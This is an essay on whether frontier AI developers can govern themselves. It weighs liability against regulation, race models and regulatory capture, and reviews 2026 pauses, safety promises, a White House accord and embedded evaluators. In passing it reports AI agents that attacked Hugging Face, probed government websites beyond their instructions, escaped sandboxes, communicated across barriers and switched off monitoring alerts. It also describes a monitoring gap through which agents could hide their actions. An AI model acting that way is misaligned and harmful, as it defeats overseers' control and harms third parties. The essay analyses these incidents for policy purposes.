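Huang wants courts and prosecutors to apply existing law to companies that cause harm. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, works out when that is likely to be enough in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He compares liability, which makes a company pay after an accident, with regulation, which requires precautions beforehand. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

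*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) observes that developers have more and earlier information than a regulator, and that some of it is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share it. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) models what happens when a regulator knows less than the companies it regulates. The regulator can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, at the level that suits the average company. The safest companies then spend too much on precautions and the most dangerous spend too little. A company that expects to pay for any harm it causes will instead match its spending to its own risk.

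This is a good argument for Huang, but it is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because an agency could separately examine each of the handful of companies that build frontier models. Developers can also know more than a regulator about a risk and still underestimate it. Shavell extends the model to such companies, whose mistake adds to any other reason they have for taking too little care. OpenAI presumably made this mistake when it resumed testing on 7 July.

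One reason not to rely on liability is that a company may escape it. Shavell notes that victims may not sue if the harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. Even a victim who knows whom to sue has to show what caused the harm, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that this will be extremely hard with autonomous systems unless developers document their work thoroughly. Courts can make up for this by raising damages. Shavell's *liability for accidents* (2008) explains that if only one victim in four succeeds, damages should be four times the harm. But raising damages doesn't help if the company couldn't pay for even the original harm.

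Administrative cost probably matters less in choosing between liability and regulation. Liability costs almost nothing to administer until someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to keep inspecting companies that may never hurt anyone. But Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. There are so few frontier developers that inspecting them should cost little compared with the harm people worry about.

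### How much a company can lose

The remaining factor is whether the company could pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call a company that can't pay in full judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with assets of 100 million dollars that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The company may go ahead because it can't lose more than its 100 million.

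Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $2 billion precaution would remove the risk. (These figures are invented.) The expected harm is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its price to society. But the company that owns the model is worth $100 billion and can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so it declines to spend $2 billion on the precaution.

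The result changes if the company is worth more. At 200 billion its expected loss equals the price of the precaution, and above that it has a reason to pay. At 500 billion or more it faces the whole expected harm of 5 billion. This is the strongest form of Trump's claim that AI executives understand they have to police themselves. The owners of a very valuable company would lose a great deal in a disaster, whether or not the victims ever collected the money.

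However, the company's caution also depends on the other figures. If victims win only half the time, its expected loss halves, and it would buy the precaution only if it were worth more than $400 billion. The harm could also be larger. With a 1% chance of $5 trillion of harm, a company worth $1 trillion would refuse any precaution costing more than $10 billion, although society would gain from spending up to $50 billion. And investors value these companies highly largely because they expect them to win an enormous market, which gives a company more to lose but also a stronger reason to reach that market first.

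The example so far assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. More often, courts make a company pay only if it was negligent, meaning it took less care than the court thinks proper. Shavell shows that the negligence rule works better than strict liability on companies with limited assets, because proper care frees them from liability altogether. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 800 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the 100-billion company half of its expected loss, or 500 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Under negligence, if a court would accept the precaution as proper care, it saves the company the full billion, so the company buys it.

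To find a company negligent, a court has to know what proper care is. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that negligence is extremely difficult to prove while frontier models are so poorly understood. It adds that a company using the industry's standard measures is unlikely to be liable, so it has little reason to develop better ones. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that existing law may be more effective than this, because courts may treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care. A company that has acknowledged catastrophic risks and promised precautions may therefore already be open to claims if it doesn't take them. If that is right, developers' promises have some legal force, but a company can also reduce its risk of being sued by promising less.

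Negligence law also mostly concerns how carefully a company does something, and rarely how much of it the company does. Shavell mentions research and development as an activity that courts would find hard to include when judging negligence. A laboratory could take proper care in every training run and still do more runs, sooner, than would be good for everyone else.

Insurance could cover the difference between the harm and the company's assets, but the company has little reason to buy it. In the first example, a fair premium for full cover would be 5 billion, and 4 billion of that would pay for losses the company would never bear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore concludes that the law would have to make insurance compulsory. It cites environmental studies that find strong evidence of companies behaving as Shavell predicts. With compulsory cover, the company would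 spend 2 billion on the precaution to avoid a 5 billion premium. This would work only if the insurer could check that the precaution was in place and someone could pay out 500 billion.

Shavell concludes that society usually does best with both liability and regulation. The safety standard sets a minimum, and the prospect of paying damages leads the more dangerous companies to go beyond it. If companies are very unlikely to be sued, or can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing to the standard. Amodei takes a similar view in a passage that thezvi quotes, opposing any weakening of liability but rejecting the idea that it can ensure safety by itself.

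### A race between two companies

A company with competitors has a further reason to leave a tool unused, because any delay may hand the market to somebody else. Suppose that two companies each choose whether to hold back or race, with these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 3 each | Company 1, rival 4 |
| **Company races** | Company 4, rival 1 | 2 each |

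If the rival holds back, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by 1 in both cases, so both companies race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and companies can end up in it without being reckless or badly informed.

Senator Adam Schiff made essentially this argument in October. MeriTalk reports that he thinks the whole industry faces a collective action problem, in which companies that put safety first risk falling behind.

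A penalty for racing can change the outcome. If the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 1, holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. With a 50% chance of detection the penalty has to be more than 2, and with a 10% chance it has to be more than 10. Ten is two and a half times what a company earns by racing alone, so the company might be unable to pay, and the threat would then be a much weaker deterrent. A government that can't raise the penalty has to get better at detecting racing.

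Customers can impose the penalty instead of a government. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which outsiders sometimes discover that a company has skipped precautions. Customers then refuse its product, so it earns nothing. With the rewards in the table, a 25% chance of discovery would cut the expected reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, which is no better than holding back. If the rival is also racing, the chance would have to be 50% to have the same effect. Between those two levels, each company does best by copying the other, so they may both hold back or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

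Shavell points out that customers who know a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the company a good reason to make it safe even without liability. This is probably the best theoretical case for Huang's claim that market forces are enough, but it requires customers to find out about the danger and care about it. It also works when the customers are the potential victims, and the July attack hurt Hugging Face, not the people who pay for ChatGPT. Customers who get a better model sooner may not mind much that someone else bore the risk.

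### What the race models disagree about

The table is based on the assumption that companies benefit from racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller rewards than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, the 4 in the table is too high, and a company that understood its own interests would hold back without a law.

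How careful a company is depends a lot on who suffers if a race ends badly. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a setback that falls on the company that cut corners, which gives that company a reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a catastrophe that hits everyone, and finds that it doesn't change the racers' behavior, however large it is.

The table helps explain this strange result. Suppose that if either company races, both suffer expected damage of 2. A company whose rival is racing suffers that damage whatever it does, so the damage doesn't affect its decision, and racing is still better by 1. But if the rival is holding back, racing now brings only 2, while holding back brings 3. The danger therefore deters a company that trusts its rival to hold back, but not one that expects its rival to race.

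*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep changing their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low, and may either race or pace themselves if it is intermediate. If the risk is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. So companies might slow down without a law if the danger were great enough and they judged it correctly.

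*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models AI companies as teams that can each choose any safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its ability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works and doesn't cause a disaster. Each team has a degree of enmity towards the others, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

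If a team cuts its safety slightly, it becomes a little more likely to win and a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. When teams don't know anyone's ability, these effects balance at a safety level of

*s = μ / (e × n)*

where μ is the range over which ability varies, e is the enmity and n is the number of teams. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams choose one fifth, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to one half, they choose full safety and the danger disappears.

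The teams in this model cut safety only so far because a disaster would hurt the winner too, whereas the companies in the table face an all-or-nothing choice. The remedy in the table's case is a penalty, while Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that their model assumes a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A company that expected to survive a disaster would cut safety further.

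In Armstrong's model, information can make a race more dangerous. If two teams each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster, knowing each other's ability raises the chance of disaster from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and can use what they know only to compete. Firms that move repeatedly can respond when a rival speeds up, but only if they can see it.

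*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. By its rough estimates, three racing laboratories would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting the computing power all three put into research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit depends on their matching it.

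In this model, requiring safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe less than slowing down does. If every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would be 53.6%. Gan therefore expects September's White House accord, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before. Publishing every discovery immediately would remove the incentive to race, because nobody could get ahead, but real open releases are late and incomplete.

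These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories race at the speed already assumed. We therefore can't learn from the model whether real companies race this hard. If they do, the model suggests that one company's pause, such as OpenAI's in September, adds much less safety than the same pause by every company.

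### Regulators have incentives too

These models leave out the government's own interests, which the economist George Stigler addressed in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation and get it designed for their benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule and can organise to get it, while each consumer loses too little to fight it. One of the most valuable favours a government can grant is keeping new competitors out.

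Suppose an audit rule costs an established laboratory 1 billion dollars a year but keeps out a newcomer that would have taken 3 billion of its profits. The laboratory has a financial reason to ask for the rule even if it makes nobody safer. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on this kind of calculation. The problem is worse because developers understand the technology better than the agency regulating them, which has to rely on them for information and probably for staff.

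In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, however, extra teams usually increase the danger, and in Gan's, more laboratories make each one race harder. A rule that keeps newcomers out might therefore both enrich the established companies and reduce the risk.

Stigler's followers have a good answer to the objection that capture is an odd argument for self-governance, since the industry writes those rules from the start. Because a company can ignore rules that its competitors have written for themselves, a bad private rule usually does less than a bad statute to stop a newcomer.

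### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also spread good practice. In his account, a careful company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its responsible practices attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to match it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

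In the two-company table, recruits and customers add a bonus for holding back. If the bonus is worth more than 1, holding back becomes the better choice, as it does with a large enough penalty. Published research also helps, by making precautions cheaper. The company worth 100 billion refused a precaution costing 2 billion, but it would buy the same protection for 500 million. Anthropic's cheaper classifiers are an example. Such progress makes the third condition easier to meet without any change in the law.

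The evidence for the bonus is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he runs the company that benefits if people believe in it. thezvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. Recruits and customers can also see a published safety policy much more easily than they can tell whether anyone is reading the alerts from an internal test.

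Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that his strategy works best for the leading company, although leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best available safety is inadequate. The recruitment effect seems most likely to spread practices that require little sacrifice. It's much harder to believe that a rival would give up months of progress to impress job candidates. thezvi also quotes Amodei's statement that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

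### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a compromise they call enforced self-regulation. Each company writes its own safety rules, and a public agency either approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting, and the agency checks their work. A company that breaks its own rules faces legal penalties.

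This arrangement uses what developers know and avoids the single standard that causes trouble in Shavell's model. It also helps with the race, because a company can't quietly drop a precaution when a competitor gets close. But a company has a reason to propose rules it can easily keep. If the agency can't tell which rules are demanding, it will approve the easy ones, and competition will push companies towards them. Ayres and Braithwaite would give public-interest groups access to the same information as the agency, partly to guard against capture.

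*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a related scheme in which developers could accept private oversight in return for protection from tort claims (ordinary lawsuits for damages) when users misuse their models. They would still be liable for breaching statutes and for harm from their own use of a model, which would probably include a break-in by agents they were testing.

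The reward could attract companies that wouldn't otherwise volunteer for oversight, but it also reduces what they could lose from misuse. If the private overseer required the 2 billion dollar precaution, the public would be better off than under liability alone, because the company worth 100 billion would otherwise refuse it. If the overseer required less, even a company worth 500 billion, which would otherwise buy the precaution to protect itself, might not buy it. Amodei rejects this kind of exchange, saying that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield a company from liability.

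## What developers have promised and what they have done

Most of the race models suggest that a developer with close rivals will seldom slow down alone. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both did so more than once, though no statute required it. Their pauses are the most direct evidence on Huang's third condition, that developers use their tools when doing so means giving something up. The strength of that evidence depends on what prompted each pause and what the company gave up.

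### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned RL runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI cited both the attack and early evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

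OpenAI had already said on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this might have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the July attack, so the slowdown was a precaution about what the model might do. Astra came out on 3 September, less than four weeks after the announcement, but it is hard to say how long the delay was because OpenAI hadn't previously announced a release date.

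OpenAI later said it paused training in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause must therefore have started around 20 September, several days before the disclosure about government websites.

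For some of those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. They also found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many web programs use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses in its own systems, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

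The pause quickly did some good, but tighter network controls can't stop an agent from switching off alerts inside a system it is supposed to repair. One agent did this two days after the pause ended.

On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Shelving a model after paying to train it is expensive. In the same week, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, as 9to5Google reported. OpenAI held back a product just as a rival was introducing one, which is close to the situation in which race models predict that a company will proceed with a release. The sacrifice may not have been very large, because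 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's first pauses also followed incidents. After OpenAI admitted responsibility for the July attack, Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own evaluation runs for anything similar. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found transcripts suggesting that models might have reached the internet, IT Brief New Zealand reports. In early September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

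Anthropic seems to have announced its training pause only after it ended, and OpenAI also announced its two-week pause afterwards. This may have been sensible for security reasons, but it gave rivals no chance to slow down in return. In the race models, much of the benefit of a pause depends on rivals matching it.

Of the delays developers have announced to a single model, Anthropic's is the longest and has the least obvious trigger. In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National. More than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders,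 are moving to safety and security work, Mathur reports. This reassignment is probably a better sign of seriousness than the delay, because those people would otherwise be improving the company's models.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, goes further than most coverage by reporting that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. It quotes Amodei as calling the setbacks "costly delays", though he didn't put a figure on the cost. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were trading more than 8% higher on the day he published the essay, but AI shares had been volatile and one day's price doesn't show much. The company had raised $81 billion in a stock market flotation 11 days earlier, and a developer with that much cash can afford to wait six weeks more easily than a smaller competitor.

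Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model to help research future ones. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. Amodei wants Congress to impose a similar wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers, about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted alone. Race theory would predict roughly this, since a company can accept a longer delay when its rivals must wait too.

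Meta also postponed a Muse model. ETV Bharat reported in September that Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety and security concerns while implying that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The delay may have been partly a response to Meta's own agents escaping from a test that summer.

| Step | Trigger | Length | Scope | Known cost | Proactive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows Astra (August) | Possible Critical cyber capability | Under four weeks from announcement to release | One model | No figure | Yes |
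| OpenAI's summer pause | Hugging Face attack; Astra's capabilities | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | Some training; smaller runs continued | No figure | Partly |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations | Transcripts suggesting internet access | – | All cyber evaluations | No figure | No |
| Anthropic's summer training pause | Two incidents reported in late July | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models | No figure | No |
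| OpenAI's September pause | Research model reached the internet | 11 days | RL training and internal use of frontier models | "A real competitive cost", by its own account | No |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Successor released in November | One model | Sales, no figure | Yes |
| Anthropic delays its next model | Higher safety standard | At least six weeks | Pre-training of one model | "Costly delays"; over 100 more staff reassigned | Yes |
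| Anthropic's wait before research use | Concern about self-improvement | 14 days per model | Use of new models in AI research | Slower research | Yes |
| Meta delays Muse | Safety and security concerns | – | One model | – | Unclear |

### Releases that continued

None of these companies stopped competing. OpenAI released Astra in September and two more models in November. CNN notes that Anthropic kept updating its Mythos and Fable models while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. According to The Next Web's summary of the first half of the year, Anthropic had withheld its most powerful model from the public in the spring, called for a coordinated slowdown and then released the model anyway.

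This is less hypocritical than it sounds. Amodei's essay asks for a slower pace of AI development and says that stopping or pausing it would be infeasible and undesirable. Holding a model back until its safeguards are ready and then releasing it is also what Huang recommends. But customers and officials mostly have to take the developer's word that the safeguards were ready.

Huang can fairly say that companies do stop when they think they should, even when stopping hurts them. But several of the stops followed a break-in or an escape, when continuing would clearly have hurt them too. OpenAI could hardly have kept running the same agents on the same network after they had attacked another company. Stopping in those conditions is weaker evidence of self-restraint than stopping when a company has had no accident and is about to lose its lead. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's delay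 come closest to meeting that stricter test, but both happened in an autumn when lawmakers and the developers' own employees were demanding caution. We don't know whether either company would have done the same without that pressure.

### Scoring companies against their promises

Pauses are rare, and developers have mostly promised more routine measures, such as testing models before release, protecting weights and publishing what they find. Researchers have tried to check systematically whether developers have kept these promises.

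The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, mostly in July and September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

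A score of zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that the company was keeping its promise, though it may still have protected its weights. Companies also have the best excuse for saying little when the subject is security, because a detailed account of their defences would help thieves. But a company that had done nothing could stay silent too, and the commitments didn't provide for anyone to inspect its security.

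In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. These frameworks are policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework. That count is easy to verify, but it includes vague frameworks as well as strict ones. The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, and the number of published frameworks doesn't show whether they would keep that promise.

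The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of outside experts grades companies in several areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D-minus. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's.

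A panel chosen by an organisation that thinks AI development is going too fast may give strict letter grades. The panel also relies partly on evidence from the companies themselves. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, OpenAI states that it gave outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. It names the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. This answer is useful and specific, but OpenAI adds that it reports the testers' findings "where possible and relevant", so the company decides which findings the public sees.

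The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by academics at Stanford and other universities, checks whether developers disclose 100 items about their data, computing power, models and users. It doesn't measure safety. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the questions were harder and the sample included new companies, so the fall doesn't show that every developer became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM is not a leader in frontier models and may have less to lose from openness than companies that are racing to be first.

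The scores therefore reflect Huang's fourth condition, that outsiders can check, more than whether the safeguards work. Even the highest-scoring companies leave a good deal out. None of these indexes showed whether OpenAI was monitoring its test runs in the spring of 2026, which turned out to matter more than most of what they measure.

### Promises that change

It is also hard to hold a company to a promise that it can rewrite. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, in September 2023. The policy divides safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic originally committed to define each level before its models reached the one below, so that it would not be setting rules for a dangerous model while under pressure to release it.

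In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* points out that the company had not finished defining ASL-4 in the way it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It also said that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. This was true, but the new policy lacked the detailed tests, included in the original promise, to warn that a model was getting close. The main list of changes on Anthropic's website didn't mention that the company had dropped the commitment, so a reader had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find out.

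The more important revision came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards.

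The argument has some force, because a careful company's pause may achieve very little if careless ones take the lead. But developers can nearly always point to a less careful rival and make the same argument. It is also hard to reconcile with the promise that Anthropic and others had made in Seoul, which did not depend on what competitors did.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines levels such as High and Critical. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

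These conditions are better than nothing, particularly the public acknowledgement, because a company with no such clause might break its promise and keep quiet. But if several developers have the same clause, safeguards could weaken across the industry without any of them breaking its word. Suppose one company releases a model with poor safeguards. A second relaxes its requirements but stays somewhat stricter than the first, and a third does the same in response to the second. The assessment of whether overall risk has increased is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

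Later in 2026, the companies showed more restraint than their written policies would have led readers to expect. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause in February, but it paused some training in the summer and delayed a model in November. OpenAI kept the right to relax its safeguards but spent much of the autumn tightening them. This is encouraging about the people in charge, but the restraint came from their judgement at the time, and their successors, or the same executives after a bad quarter, could judge differently.

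### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that Trump praised as self-policing is a single page long. He signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang. Each company agreed to four layers of controls, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

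1. Internal controls, which monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access.
2. An internal team, which checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls from outside.
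4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design resembles the way a large company handles its accounts, which fits Huang's comparison between safety testing and financial audits. Each layer also checks the one before it. OpenAI might have acted on the warnings it received before the July attack if an internal team had been responsible for following them up and a board committee had asked what came of them.

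However, the accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how auditors should test, according to Business Standard, so each company can choose its own auditor and agree the terms. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings. A critical report could therefore improve a company's safety without giving customers or prosecutors any of the information that Huang's argument depends on.

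The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in its briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs are already suing over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development. The firm also observes that many developers already had internal safety teams. For them, the outside auditor and the board's role are probably what could change most.

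Huang had told audiences earlier that month that no new laws were needed. But according to The Western Journal, the accord he signed accepts that turning the four layers into law could eventually be sensible. The wording is tentative enough for him to sign without contradicting himself, but it means the accord is not quite the alternative to legislation that its supporters describe.

The signatories took more than two months to set dates. On 3 December they met members of the administration's AI task force, and the White House then published a timetable, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have a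 board committee meet by then to review whether they are complying.

In early December, all four layers still had deadlines ahead of them, though some companies were well ahead of the timetable on outside assessment. The accord has no penalty for missing a date. If a signatory missed one, the White House would have to decide whether to embarrass a company whose president it had recently praised.

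### Letting evaluators in

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further than the accord requires by bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons for using them. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, which would have been too late to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Some risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use and who responds to an alert. Outsiders can't check those procedures by questioning a finished model. Apollo stands to gain work from this argument, but the July attack supports both points.

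Evaluators had tried more limited versions earlier in the year. In February and March, METR studied the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

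METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

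Two outsiders found these flaws in three weeks, just after an incident that had given OpenAI good reason to look for them itself. This is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can improve safety. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

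Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more open. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic has given up the right to block what METR publishes. It can ask METR to leave out only narrow kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks an omission was justified.

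METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. However, a bank can't remove its inspectors, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

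Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Its choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator is in tension with that principle. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that anyone embedded in a laboratory shouldn't have other significant business with it. Companies also pay their financial auditors, so payment alone needn't disqualify Accenture. The joint business is harder to defend, because a damaging report could hurt a group that Accenture helps run.

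OpenAI's programme came later and is narrower. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
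- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, and will assess the company's monitoring separately.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.
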